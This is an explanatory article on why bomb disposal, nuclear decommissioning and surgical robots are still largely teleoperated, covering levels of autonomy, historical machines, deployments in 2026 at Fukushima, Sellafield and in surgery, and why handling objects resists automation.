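# Why people still operate bomb disposal, nuclear cleanup and surgical robots by remote control

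## What teleoperation is and how it differs from autonomy

Teleoperation is the control of a robot from a distance by a person who commands its movements continuously. In bomb disposal, a soldier steers a tracked vehicle up to a suspect car. At a nuclear site, a technician behind a shielding wall moves a pair of mechanical arms. In a hospital, a surgeon at a console moves instruments inside a patient on the other side of the room. Autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions without a person commanding each one, and most of these robots lack it or do not use it. Engineers have been trying to give them some autonomy since about 1980 at the latest, but people still operate most of them.

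Machines have taken over some tasks, even in surgery, so autonomy must be harder for some tasks than for others. Following a single command helps show what the operator contributes.

### One command around the loop

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, defined teleoperation as the extension of a person's sensing and manipulating to a remote place. Information therefore has to come back as well as go out. Suppose a technician wants to unscrew the cap of a canister on the far side of a thick wall. The technician holds the handle of a "master" arm, a copy of the robot arm beyond the wall, and twists. Sensors in the master's joints measure the new angles. A controller compares them with the robot arm's angles and drives the robot's motors until the two match. The command crosses the wall over a link, perhaps a cable or a radio channel, and a camera sends a picture back.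 The technician sees that the jaws have slipped a little, grips harder and twists again. The delay between giving a command and seeing or feeling its result is called latency, and the work gets harder as latency grows.

The arm can also return a sense of touch. *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments* (Martin and Hamel, 1984) describes how this works in machines from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. If x_m is the position of the master arm and x_s is the position of the robot arm, then, ignoring damping, the robot's motor pushes with a force of about K(x_m − x_s), where K is a fixed setting of the controller. In free air the robot arm keeps up and the difference stays near zero. When the cap sticks, the robot arm stops while the operator's hand keeps going, so the difference grows. The operator feels the cap stick because the controller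 uses the same difference to drive the master's motor backwards, with a force of about rK(x_m − x_s), where r is the share of the force that the designer wants the operator to feel.

Force feedback makes a practical difference in remote handling. Ray Goertz, who led the early work on such arms at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, described manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". Every grasp begins with a collision, and Goertz pointed out in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that an arm that does not yield readily can puncture or break what it touches. In Martin and Hamel's comparison, a pair of arms with force feedback took about 8 times as long to do a task as a person's bare hands, while a joystick without force feedback took 60 to 80 times as long. Even the figure of 8 is probably too low, since Goertz complained that the testers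 behind a similar figure had picked only jobs the manipulator could do.

Martin and Hamel also show that the control systems of teleoperated and autonomous arms differ little. If a computer replaces the person and the master arm, and plays back a list of positions that somebody taught it earlier, the result is roughly the control system of a factory robot. The motors, position sensors and amplifiers are much alike, but each target position now comes from the recorded list instead of a person moving the master arm. A recorded list works well if the cap is always in the same place and never sticks.

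### Four ways to unscrew a cap

An operator and a robot can also share the work in several ways that fall between controlling the robot by hand and having it follow a recorded list. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) uses four levels of autonomy, which the canister example can illustrate.

At the lowest level, called direct control, which includes teleoperation, the operator brings the gripper to the cap, closes the jaws, twists, lets go, turns back and twists again. Even here, software converts the operator's hand movements into the speeds of half a dozen joints, but it makes no decisions about the task.

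Under shared control, the operator and the software both guide the same movement. To unscrew a cap, for example, the operator might lower the arm and make the twisting motion while software keeps the gripper aligned with the cap's axis. The Steady Hand robot, which Johns Hopkins University developed for retinal surgery, also uses shared control. The surgeon guides the instrument, and the robot reduces the effect of hand tremor by adding a counteracting force in proportion to what it senses at the tip.

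In supervised autonomy, the operator gives an order and the machine carries it out. The operator marks the cap in the camera picture and orders the robot to unscrew it. The robot plans the grip and makes the turns, while the operator watches and can stop or correct it. CyberKnife, a machine that aims radiation at tumours, works in a similar way. It generates a treatment plan, the surgeon adjusts the plan, and the robot delivers the beams while the surgeon watches. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan built a system called SUPERMAN that left the unpredictable parts of a task to the person and gave the well-defined subtasks to the machine. Martin and Hamel date the demonstration to 1980.

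Under full autonomy, nobody watches the robot. Given the goal of emptying the canister, it determines that the cap must come off, finds and removes it, and deals with a jammed thread by itself. Its movements may be identical to those under supervised autonomy, but the robot, rather than a person, must detect when something has gone wrong. Detecting problems is a large part of an operator's job. In 2017, Yip and Das knew of no surgical system that could work without human involvement.

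### Why autonomy belongs to a task

Schemes like this one encourage people to assign a whole robot to a single level, which works badly. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* notes that published lists of levels rarely agree with one another, and that the phrase "autonomous robot" makes one listener think of a vacuum cleaner and another of a killing machine. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, chose a more useful definition, which applies autonomy to a robot's individual actions. Schuette's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* quotes the board's definition of autonomy as a capability that enables "a particular action of a system" to be automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing.

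Autonomy has to be judged task by task, not for a robot as a whole. A bomb disposal robot might drive itself across a car park, then wait for a person to take the controls before its gripper touches the car door. It has supervised autonomy for driving but none for manipulation (grasping, cutting, turning or otherwise handling objects). Real machines are also mixed. Yip and Das list one surgical robot, EndoBot, under direct control, shared control and supervised autonomy. In the nuclear field, *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025) proposes pre-programmed motions for work in a glovebox, the sealed cabinet in which staff handle dangerous material. The robot would open the hatch, pick up a tool, scan the floor and return to the start using these motions, and the operator would steer by hand in between. Sheridan thought that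 the choice of what to automate had no general solution and that engineers would probably have to make it again in each new context.

A level of autonomy also describes how people use a machine, and they may use it with much less autonomy than it is capable of. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, can move autonomously, according to Yip and Das, but is not approved to do so. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, says that its systems are not programmed to perform surgery on their own and that a surgeon controls the whole procedure.

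### Three machines and what they were for

Nuclear manipulators came first. In the late 1940s Goertz's group at Argonne built an electric arm with a separate switch for each motion. A general-purpose arm needs seven motions: three to place an object, three to orient it, and one to grip. Operators had to work these one switch at a time, by trial and error, so the group dropped the design. It turned to paired arms, in which the operator moves one and the other follows. The first pair, in 1948, used mechanical linkages, and the operator watched through a shielded window. An electric version with force feedback followed in 1954, and together with closed-circuit television it let the operator sit at any distance. Goertz estimated that the paired arms were about ten times as fast as the switches, but they were still far slower than bare hands. The laboratories accepted this because the material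 behind the wall was radioactive; arms that slow would not have been worth using just to save labour. Martin and Hamel write that makers of industrial robots wanted more output for each unit of labour cost, whereas builders of teleoperators judged their machines by how faithfully they reproduced what a person's arms could do.

Bomb disposal got its robot under greater pressure. When the British army deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969, its specialists still dismantled bombs by hand. Eight of them died between January 1971 and August 1972, according to a former bomb disposal officer whose letter a member of parliament read out in a debate that Hansard (1998) records. A new weapon called Pigstick could wreck a bomb's circuitry with a jet of water, but somebody had to place its muzzle within three inches of the bomb, and it was nearly useless against car bombs. Lieutenant-Colonel Miller, a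 trials officer at a military vehicle establishment, took the chassis of a powered garden wheelbarrow and made it into a remote-controlled vehicle that could fix a tow rope to a suspect car. Later attachments let it carry Pigstick and other weapons to the target. As it happens, Miller's idea grew out of a labour-saving rig for mowing the lawn at home. The army wanted Wheelbarrow for a different reason, which a British officer put to Shephard Media's *UK still trusts aged systems for EOD missions* (2011) as a standing principle: "always put a robot into harm's way". (EOD is explosive ordnance disposal, the finding, making safe and removal of bombs and munitions.)

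Surgery differs from bomb disposal and nuclear cleanup because the operating theatre is not dangerous to the surgeon, who sits only a few metres from the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci surgical robot in July 2000 to assist in "the accurate control" of instruments for keyhole surgery, according to the clearance record in Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments, Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System*. The robot gives the surgeon a magnified three-dimensional view, instruments that bend at a "wrist" inside the body, and software that filters out hand tremor. But Bren (2000), in the FDA's magazine, reported that while 113 operations with the robot were about as safe and effective as 132 standard ones, they took 40 to 50 minutes longer, partly because the surgeons were new to it. Yip and Das add that a da Vinci operation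 needs a larger skilled team than ordinary keyhole surgery, since assistants must stand at the bedside while the surgeon sits at the console.

### The candidate causes, and how to test them

A machine that exists to carry a person's hands into a dangerous place, or to steady them, gives its owner no immediate reason to dispense with the person. That goes some way to explain how the three fields began. It explains less well why they have stayed so close to where they began, through decades in which computers became vastly cheaper and more capable. There are six candidates:

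1. Manipulation: software may be unable to handle objects reliably when their shape, stiffness or position is uncertain.
2. The communication link: over short distances the link may be good enough for a person to steer directly, so that nothing forces decisions onto the robot.
3. Proof of safety: a site or regulator may want a safety case, meaning a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place, and such an argument may be much harder to make for a machine that picks its own actions.
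4. Liability: hospitals, armies and manufacturers may prefer an arrangement in which a person commanded every movement and can answer for the result.
5. Operator trust: the people who use a robot may be unwilling to rely on it, even where there is good assurance that it will behave as expected.
6. Institutions and money: purchasing rules, professional interests and small numbers of dissimilar jobs may make an operator the cheaper or easier choice.

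Most of these causes are easy to find in any of the fields. In nuclear decommissioning, *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments* reports that regulations in the United Kingdom and elsewhere often require the operator to be in complete control. It also cites an estimate that uncertainty about what a sealed cell contains can reach 300%, based on comparing the preliminary plan with the work the cell actually required. A rule and a physical difficulty are therefore both present, but we can't tell from this which one keeps the operator in place. Showing that a cause made a difference requires removing it, or finding a case where it was already missing, and seeing whether control passes to the machine.

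Bone surgery avoids much of the difficulty of handling living tissue, because bone is stiff and keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits when the operation starts. ROBODOC, a robot for knee replacement, cuts the cavity for the implant by itself, following a plan the surgeon has checked, while the surgeon supervises. With the MAKO system, the surgeon still moves the cutting tool, and the robot only stops it from leaving a permitted zone. Yip and Das see little technological reason for this difference, and attribute it to the FDA's approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand over to a computer. ROBODOC's autonomy suggests that the difficulty of handling tissue is one reason surgeons keep control of other robots, but it can't be the only reason, because surgeons using MAKO also work on bone and still move the tool themselves.

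The test can miss a real cause. If the law demands an operator and the software also cannot manage the cap, either is enough to keep the person there, so removing only one changes nothing. A removal that has no effect therefore rules out a cause only if the other causes were already gone. The test can also give one cause too much credit when several things change together. Three bomb disposal operators died in Northern Ireland in the sixteen months after the Wheelbarrow robot arrived, compared with eight in the twenty months before. But Pigstick had come into use earlier the same year, and new rules made operators wait longer before they approached a bomb. The officer who supplied the figures would not attribute the fall to Wheelbarrow alone. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis that examines each fatal incident,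 argues that the most important changes were in how the teams thought about the bombers.

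## How much of the work people still control in 2026

People have handed some parts of these jobs to machines and kept others, so an explanation has to account for which parts they kept. Work with a remote robot usually has four parts. Driving takes the robot to where the work is. In the approach, the arm brings a tool up to the target without touching it. Contact starts when the tool grips, cuts or pushes. At some point, somebody also has to make an irreversible decision, such as firing a charge at a bomb or cutting through an artery. Surgical robots don't drive anywhere, but getting a camera and instruments into position inside the body is similar enough to count as driving here.

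News coverage often confuses what robots do in daily service with what they have done in trials or are meant to do in future. The difference is greatest in bomb disposal and nuclear work, where most recent autonomy exists only in trials and plans.

### Bomb disposal

The US armed forces are still buying bomb disposal robots that a person has to steer. In January 2026 L3Harris Technologies, an American defence company, announced a contract to supply the Navy and Marine Corps with 34 of its large T7 robots. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, describes an arm that can lift nearly 300 pounds and carry a range of tools for disarming bombs. The technician controls the arm while watching through several cameras, and vibrations give a rough sense of touch. The T7's tracks let it climb stairs, but a person still has to drive it.

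The Air Force had already bought 170 T7s in 2021. Technicians who trained on the first of them said they preferred the T7 for its long battery life, speed and flexibility, which are all useful in a robot that a person steers. The new contract also includes training for everyone who will operate the robots.

Bomb disposal robots in service can make a few movements on their own. Some models can fold the arm into a stored pose when the technician presses a button, or drive back along their route after losing the radio signal. These movements are in free space, and a mistake usually causes a delay of a few minutes. The technician still controls the render-safe procedure, the steps that stop an explosive device from functioning.

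British trials have gone further. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* reproduces a February 2025 release from the UK Ministry of Defence about a four-day trial by its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The robots, some of them four-legged "robot dogs", opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs and inspected home-made bombs, then fired disruptors like Pigstick at the bombs. Drones with AI software looked for threats and people, and the ministry wants to use such drones to watch the safety cordon.

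The ministry uses the word "autonomous" for the doors and for the drones' detection of threats and people, but not for the firing. The benefits it lists include a lighter burden on the operator and "increasing the number of tasks that robots can perform remotely", which means more teleoperation. So the trial seems to have moved some of the work around the bomb to software and left the firing to a person. It is harder to judge how well the software did, because the announcement gives no success rates and the organisers of a demonstration can choose the doors.

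Still, opening a door also involves contact. The gripper has to find the handle, turn it and follow the door through an arc while the robot's body moves out of the way. If the gripper slips, the robot can try again, but a technician who fires a disruptor at the wrong part of a bomb may not get a second attempt. The two tasks therefore differ in both difficulty and the consequences of a mistake, and we can't tell from the trial which difference kept the technician in charge.

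Driving the robot dogs is also shared control, although operators call it remote control. The operator gives a direction and a speed, while software chooses the steps and keeps the balance. No one could keep the robot upright by placing its four feet one at a time with a joystick.

### Nuclear cleanup

The hardest nuclear job now under way is probably at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The three hold about 880 tonnes of fuel debris (Ida, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, 2026), a mixture of reactor fuel and the structures that melted with it. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has so far removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026), roughly one billionth of the total.

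TEPCO was only after samples, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast a remotely operated arm can work. Engineers needed to know what condition the debris was in and how to reach it before they could plan to remove it in bulk. A 2019 investigation found that a remote tool could grasp and move some of the deposits in reactor 2, but that others looked much more difficult. *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026) describes the remotely operated telescoping tool that brought out the first piece, barely larger than a grain of rice, thirteen years after the accident.

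On 2 October 2026 TEPCO put a much bigger arm into reactor 2, through an opening once used to move control-rod equipment. The remotely operated arm is 22 metres long, according to the technology journalist Jin (2026) in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»*. For about half a year, operators will use it mainly to survey the reactor, collecting images and three-dimensional measurements and cutting away rails and cables in its path with high-pressure water jets. Engineers will then use the findings to design new equipment. TEPCO expects to start removing more debris in 2027, probably several grams.

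TEPCO is also removing much more predictable objects from the same building. When work began in June 2026, a pool on the fifth floor held 587 spent fuel assemblies and 28 unused ones, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). Radiation there reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour. International guidance allows nuclear workers an average of 20 millisieverts a year, so a person standing by the pool would receive that amount in four to seven hours. TEPCO therefore uses a remote-controlled crane to put the assemblies one by one into a transport container under water. By mid-August it had removed all the unused assemblies and the first seven spent ones, as Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026) reports, and it hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028.

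Unlike the debris, these assemblies are intact, much alike and stored in known places. Those conditions are close to the ones in which a robot can play back a recorded list of positions, yet TEPCO's staff still control the crane remotely. Perhaps people stay at the controls for reasons besides the strangeness of the debris. Or the crane may already do more by itself than "remote-controlled" suggests, since cranes and other industrial machines often automate the simple parts of a lift without anyone calling it autonomy. The news reports don't include enough detail to tell.

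The Japanese government wants robots at the Fukushima plant to work more autonomously. It and TEPCO planned to set up a consortium with start-ups, manufacturers and universities during 2026 to work out how to use "physical AI", their term for AI that controls robots autonomously. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of a report in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, lists as candidates drones to survey the buildings, robots to collect data, and arms to cut out and remove pipes. Only the arms would make contact, and they would start with pipes that are in the way, although the plan also mentions retrieving debris. Japan's industry ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. Developers have about a decade, because TEPCO does not plan large-scale debris retrieval until fiscal 2037, at reactor 3. Nothing in the plan yet shows that AI can do the job.

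Britain's largest nuclear cleanup is at Sellafield in Cumbria, where the authorities don't expect to finish until 2125. A trial there used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for tasks such as inspection, data gathering and cleaning up. The operators worked from a science park about eight miles away, according to the IET, a British professional body for engineers. Earlier remote work had still needed an operator on the site. The trial removed that need, but apart from the walking, the division of work between operator and robot stayed much the same.

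Much of the research money has also gone into tools for human operators. British public bodies and TEPCO ran LongOps, a £12 million project, for three and a half years. It was intended to help clean up Fukushima, a damaged 1950s reactor at Sellafield, and JET, a retired fusion machine near Oxford. The UK Atomic Energy Authority led the project, and its *LongOps Project Report* (2025) describes the main product as a digital mock-up, a virtual model of the workplace that is kept in step with the real one by sensor data. Operators can use the model to plan a job, train, rehearse, and then follow the real robot arm. They can also feel the virtual objects through their controls.

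Some of this software takes over small parts of the work. TEPCO's manager for large-scale debris retrieval writes in the report that the prototype gives operators suggested paths for a long-reach arm. The project also studied how to cancel out vibration in long, flexible arms, much as the Steady Hand robot does with a surgeon's tremor. But the people who run these sites expect to keep employing operators. The director of the JET cleanup, which will take more than fifteen years, wants the simulators so that he can train several new operators while the current ones keep working. According to the report's introduction, decommissioning "requires people to make difficult decisions on a daily basis".

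### Surgery

Surgery has the best data. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 37,981 regulatory records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots that gained a further clearance in those years. They rated each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Share |
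|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists while the surgeon controls it continuously | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | Also works out a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | Makes decisions more independently of the surgeon | 0 | 0% |

Level 1 includes both direct and shared control, since the surgeon still controls the robot throughout, even when it filters out tremor. At Levels 2 and 3, which are forms of supervised autonomy, the surgeon reviews the robot's planned action and decides whether it should go ahead.

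The seven robots above Level 1 hand over quite different things. The Senhance system moves its own camera. CorPath GRX, which works inside blood vessels, has a set of automatic movements that help the doctor navigate. A biopsy robot called Mona Lisa positions the guide for the needle, and TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. That leaves three robots, or 6% of the 49, that remove bone, prostate tissue or hair follicles by themselves. (These aren't quite the same three as at Level 3: the prostate robot is at Level 2 and Mona Lisa is at Level 3.)

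The data in Lee and colleagues' study only weakly support the trend they see towards greater autonomy, or their claim that further increases are "seemingly inevitable". Of the 15 robots in the study that the FDA first cleared before 2015, 12 (80%) were at Level 1, compared with 30 of the 34 (88%) first cleared from 2015 onwards. The newer robots were therefore no more autonomous than the older ones, but the numbers are small and the older group leaves out robots that never received another clearance, so this doesn't show that autonomy is declining. Three of the newer robots reached Level 2, in 2017 and 2023. The only one at Level 3, TSolution One, was first cleared in 2015 and is a successor to the bone-cutting robot ROBODOC.

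The zero in the bottom row also depends on definitions. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on Lee and colleagues' count and states that no Level 4 or 5 device is in clinical use. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from the same month, puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the eye at Level 4. The two papers largely agree about what the machines do, but they differ over how to classify a robot that carries out an approved plan by itself while a surgeon watches, and over whether an eye laser is a surgical robot. Lee and colleagues covered only devices in the FDA's moderate-risk class that met their definition of a surgical robot, and their list includes no eye lasers. A wider definition would make surgery look considerably more automated.

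Counting models also gives a hair-transplant robot the same weight as the da Vinci, which is at Level 1. Teleoperated surgery is growing quickly. Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci systems in 2025, up from about 2,683,000 in 2024, according to Intuitive (2026). At the end of June 2026, 11,710 of the machines were in place. Intuitive (2026) expects the number of operations to grow by 13.5% to 15.5% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 3.6 million.

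The computing power of Intuitive's latest surgical robot, the da Vinci 5, is over 10,000 times that of an older model, the Xi, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). In September 2026 the company announced European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces, something nuclear operators have had since the 1950s. The surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments, and a lack of computing power is probably not the reason.

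Nobody has repeated Lee and colleagues' classification for the years since 2023, so recent changes are harder to measure. *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous*, from RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems by December 2026, though it may count them differently from Lee and colleagues. In July the FDA authorised Ottava, a Johnson & Johnson robot built into the operating table. Reuters' *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) describes Ottava as the company's entry into soft-tissue surgery, which is the da Vinci's market.

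Some companies are also working to move surgeons farther from patients, much as the Sellafield trial did with its operators. Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that surgeons abroad have begun to operate from hundreds of miles away, and that manufacturers are preparing for such operations to become available to more patients. The FDA is addressing remote surgery and autonomy at the same time. It issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September, and its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a two-day workshop, starting on 2 December, on both autonomous and teleoperated devices.

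### Who controls which part

The table puts the three fields side by side. It describes machines in service unless it mentions a trial or a prototype.

| Field | Driving or positioning | Approach | Contact | Irreversible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | Technician steers; software handles balance on legged robots in trials | Technician, with stored arm poses on some models | Technician; robots opened doors by themselves in the Dstl trial | Technician |
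| Nuclear cleanup | Operator steers; software handled the walking in the Sellafield trial | Operator; the LongOps prototype suggests paths for the arm | Operator | Operators and the people who plan the job |
| Surgery | Surgeon on the da Vinci; Senhance moves its own camera | Surgeon on most robots; Mona Lisa positions its own needle guide | Surgeon on most robots; three of the 49 remove tissue by themselves | Surgeon, who approves the plan before the robot starts |

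These robots therefore have some autonomy, though official language sometimes implies otherwise. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon controls all such machines directly and continuously. Lee and colleagues point out that this description no longer fits every robot the agency has cleared. In all three fields, software does some of the driving or positioning, at least in trials. It does much less of the work that involves physical contact, and only with doors or with tissue that a surgeon has already marked out in a plan. The last column of the table contains no exceptions.

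A surgeon who approves a plan for milling a thigh bone makes one decision, and the robot then makes many cuts that nobody can undo. The surgeon can stop the robot but doesn't choose each cut. A person can therefore keep the irreversible decision and leave the physical work to a robot, but only if the person can decide before the work starts. Surgeons can do this because a scan shows them the bone before the operation. Technicians facing a home-made bomb and operators at Fukushima have no comparable picture, and often have to touch an object to find out what it is.

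## Why handling objects is hard to automate

Handling an object is hard to automate when the robot must touch it to find out what it is, because the robot has to start work before it has finished examining the object.

To unscrew the cap of a canister by itself, a robot has to find the cap in the camera picture and estimate what the picture doesn't show directly, such as how far away the cap is and how tightly it has stuck. Then it has to plan a grip and a path for the arm, turn the cap without crushing it, and correct itself if the jaws slip. A teleoperator does all this too, mostly without thinking about it. A factory robot that plays back a recorded list of positions can skip most of these steps.

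### What goes wrong in each field

In surgery, living tissue makes estimating and planning difficult. The bowel moves as the patient breathes and changes shape when a tool pulls on it, so a plan may be out of date after a single stitch. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) write in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* that planning before the operation, which works for rigid tissue, is not viable here. Keyhole instruments also bend, and it is hard to sense how much force the tip is applying. Blood can hide the target. A surgeon can remove a misplaced stitch, which leaves another hole in the bowel, but cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct.

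In nuclear work, the trouble often starts earlier, with perception. The waste may be a heap of undocumented objects, and the camera sees only one side of it. Radiation adds noise to the picture and gradually damages the sensor. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, a 2022 report on a field exercise, describes how even human operators struggled when they used a remote robot to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and release a tiny steel ball at the top. They found the task difficult and stressful, partly because of poor light, a narrow view and lagging cameras. Software would have had to use the same pictures. Even with a clear view, a robot can't see whether a pipe is full of liquid or rusted through, and pulling one object out of a heap can move the rest.

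The maker of a home-made bomb may have designed it to defeat handling, a difficulty that nuclear cleanup and surgery don't share. The parts that matter are usually out of sight. A robot could learn about a piece of debris by touching it, but a bomb-maker may have prepared for that touch. Experience is also a less reliable guide than in the other two fields, because a bomb-maker who learns how robots recognise a device can build the next one differently. Software trained on earlier devices could then be confident and wrong. There may be no chance to correct a mistake, since the first serious one can destroy the robot and whatever the technician was trying to protect.

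### How errors add up

A robot that rarely fails at any single step can still fail often at a job with many steps. Suppose a job has k steps, the robot gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the robot finishes with probability p^k. For a 17-step job, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 84% of the time (0.99^17), and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 42% of the time. To finish 99 such jobs in 100, a robot could make only about one mistake in every 1,700 steps.

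Even in short jobs, a robot can succeed at grasping more often than it completes the task. *ROBOCYCLE* (Hilario-Cruz, García-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that sorts rubbish to Tokyo's recycling standards and unscrews the caps of plastic bottles. The robot succeeded in 90.3% of its grasps but only 84.3% of its tasks. If each task needed one good grasp, the remaining steps went wrong about 7% of the time.

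In real tasks, the steps aren't independent, so one mistake can make another more likely. A badly placed stitch, for example, pulls the tissue out of shape and makes the next stitch harder. And once a robot that learned by copying people drifts a little, it is in a position those people never got into, so it has no example of what to do there.

A robot is much more likely to finish a long job if it can repair its mistakes. If it gets a step right the first time with probability p, and notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of completing the step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). A robot that gets 90% of its steps right and repairs nothing will finish a 17-step job about 17% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate at each step rises to 99% and it finishes about 84% of the time, as often as a robot that makes a tenth as many mistakes but can't repair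 any.

For r to be high, the robot has to detect the mistake, and the mistake has to be correctable. A robot can pick up a dropped bottle cap, but it may not be able to repair a severed artery, and it can't undo a detonation. A rate of slips that would be a nuisance in a recycling plant could therefore rule a robot out of bomb disposal.

### Stitching a bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two ends of cut bowel back together. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) describes tests on pig bowel outside the body and in living pigs, through an open incision. People first placed fluorescent markers on the tissue, then a camera tracked the markers and software worked out where the stitches should go. The robot's stitches were more even than those of experienced surgeons and resisted leaks better. But Strickland's *Autonomous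 Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that the researchers helped in about 40% of the trials, in one case by holding the thread. Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist Strickland consulted, also questioned the choice of task, because surgeons can often join bowel with a stapler in seconds.

The 2022 version of STAR operated through small incisions on tissue that moved with breathing. A neural network tracked the markers to detect when the bowel was briefly still. STAR then generated stitching plans, the operator chose one, and the robot placed a stitch and took a new picture. If the tissue had shifted by more than 3 millimetres, STAR prompted the operator to approve a new plan. If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position and had the robot repeat the stitch.

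The surgical robot STAR placed 118 stitches across five samples of artificial bowel, about 24 per sample, and got 83% of them right at the first attempt. If the misses had been independent, the robot would have completed a whole sample without a miss about 1% of the time. So even though most stitches succeeded at the first attempt, the operator had to be there for practically every operation.

In four living pigs, the share of stitches that were correct on the first try fell to 66% (57 of 86). Saeidi and colleagues blame swollen tissue that didn't fit the tool's jaws, differences in the pigs' size and bending of the tool, among other things. For safety, they also required the operator to approve each firing of the needle. The operation took 62 minutes on average, compared with 25.6 minutes for a surgeon who did it by hand on a fifth pig.

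That surgeon got only 12 of 21 stitches (57%) right first time, slightly worse than the robot. One operation is weak evidence, but surgeons also made more corrections per stitch than STAR on artificial bowel, both by hand and with a da Vinci. STAR was no less precise than the surgeons, but it needed its operator to spot and redo bad stitches, which the surgeons did themselves. In the terms used above, the robot's p was at least as good as the surgeons', and its r without the operator was close to zero.

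It is less clear that the finished joints were equally good. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, but when the joints were tested after a week, two of the robot's four leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch. The other two held at 1.2, the highest pressure in the test, and so did the surgeon's.

### Seventeen steps on a gallbladder

A later robot from some of the same researchers was designed around correcting mistakes. SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal. It must find the duct and the artery, put three clips on each, and cut between the clips. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes this as a 17-task sequence that takes minutes, whereas the team's earlier work automated tasks that took a few seconds.

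SRT-H uses imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to turn camera pictures into movements by copying recordings of people doing the job. It has two networks. Every three seconds, the first uses recent pictures to produce an instruction in plain words, such as to grab the gallbladder, or a correction if it detects that something has gone wrong, such as to move the left gripper closer. The second turns those words into about two seconds of movement. The robot is a da Vinci with ordinary colour cameras, and it needs no markers on the tissue.

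People produced the training data by operating the da Vinci by hand for about 17 hours on 34 pig gallbladders, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The summary counts roughly 16,000 short clips, while the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000 demonstrations. In some of them, the operators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recorded how to recover. Axel Krieger, one of the lead researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that anticipating the robot's mistakes in this way was probably the most complex part of the work.

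In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were new to it. It completed all eight without anyone intervening, although people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it also worked when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye. It was nearly 41% slower than the one surgeon it was compared with. Krieger said the team ran it slowly on purpose so that they could step in.

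The individual predictions were much less reliable than the operations. The planning network chose the right next step 97% of the time, but when it had to choose a correction, it chose the right one only 70% of the time. It made a decision every three seconds, or a hundred in five minutes. If every wrong choice of step had ruined the operation, the robot would have completed five minutes of surgery about once in twenty attempts. It did far better because most wrong choices did no lasting harm and it could choose again three seconds later.

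Some surgical mistakes can't be fixed by trying again. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a single-camera version of SRT-H, a surgical robot control system, in a simulation generated by an AI model. The failures included missing the duct with the scissors and grabbing and cutting the wrong tube. Eight successes are too few to show how rare such an error would be in real tissue. The eight organs also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with the breath, two of the things that make living tissue hard to handle.

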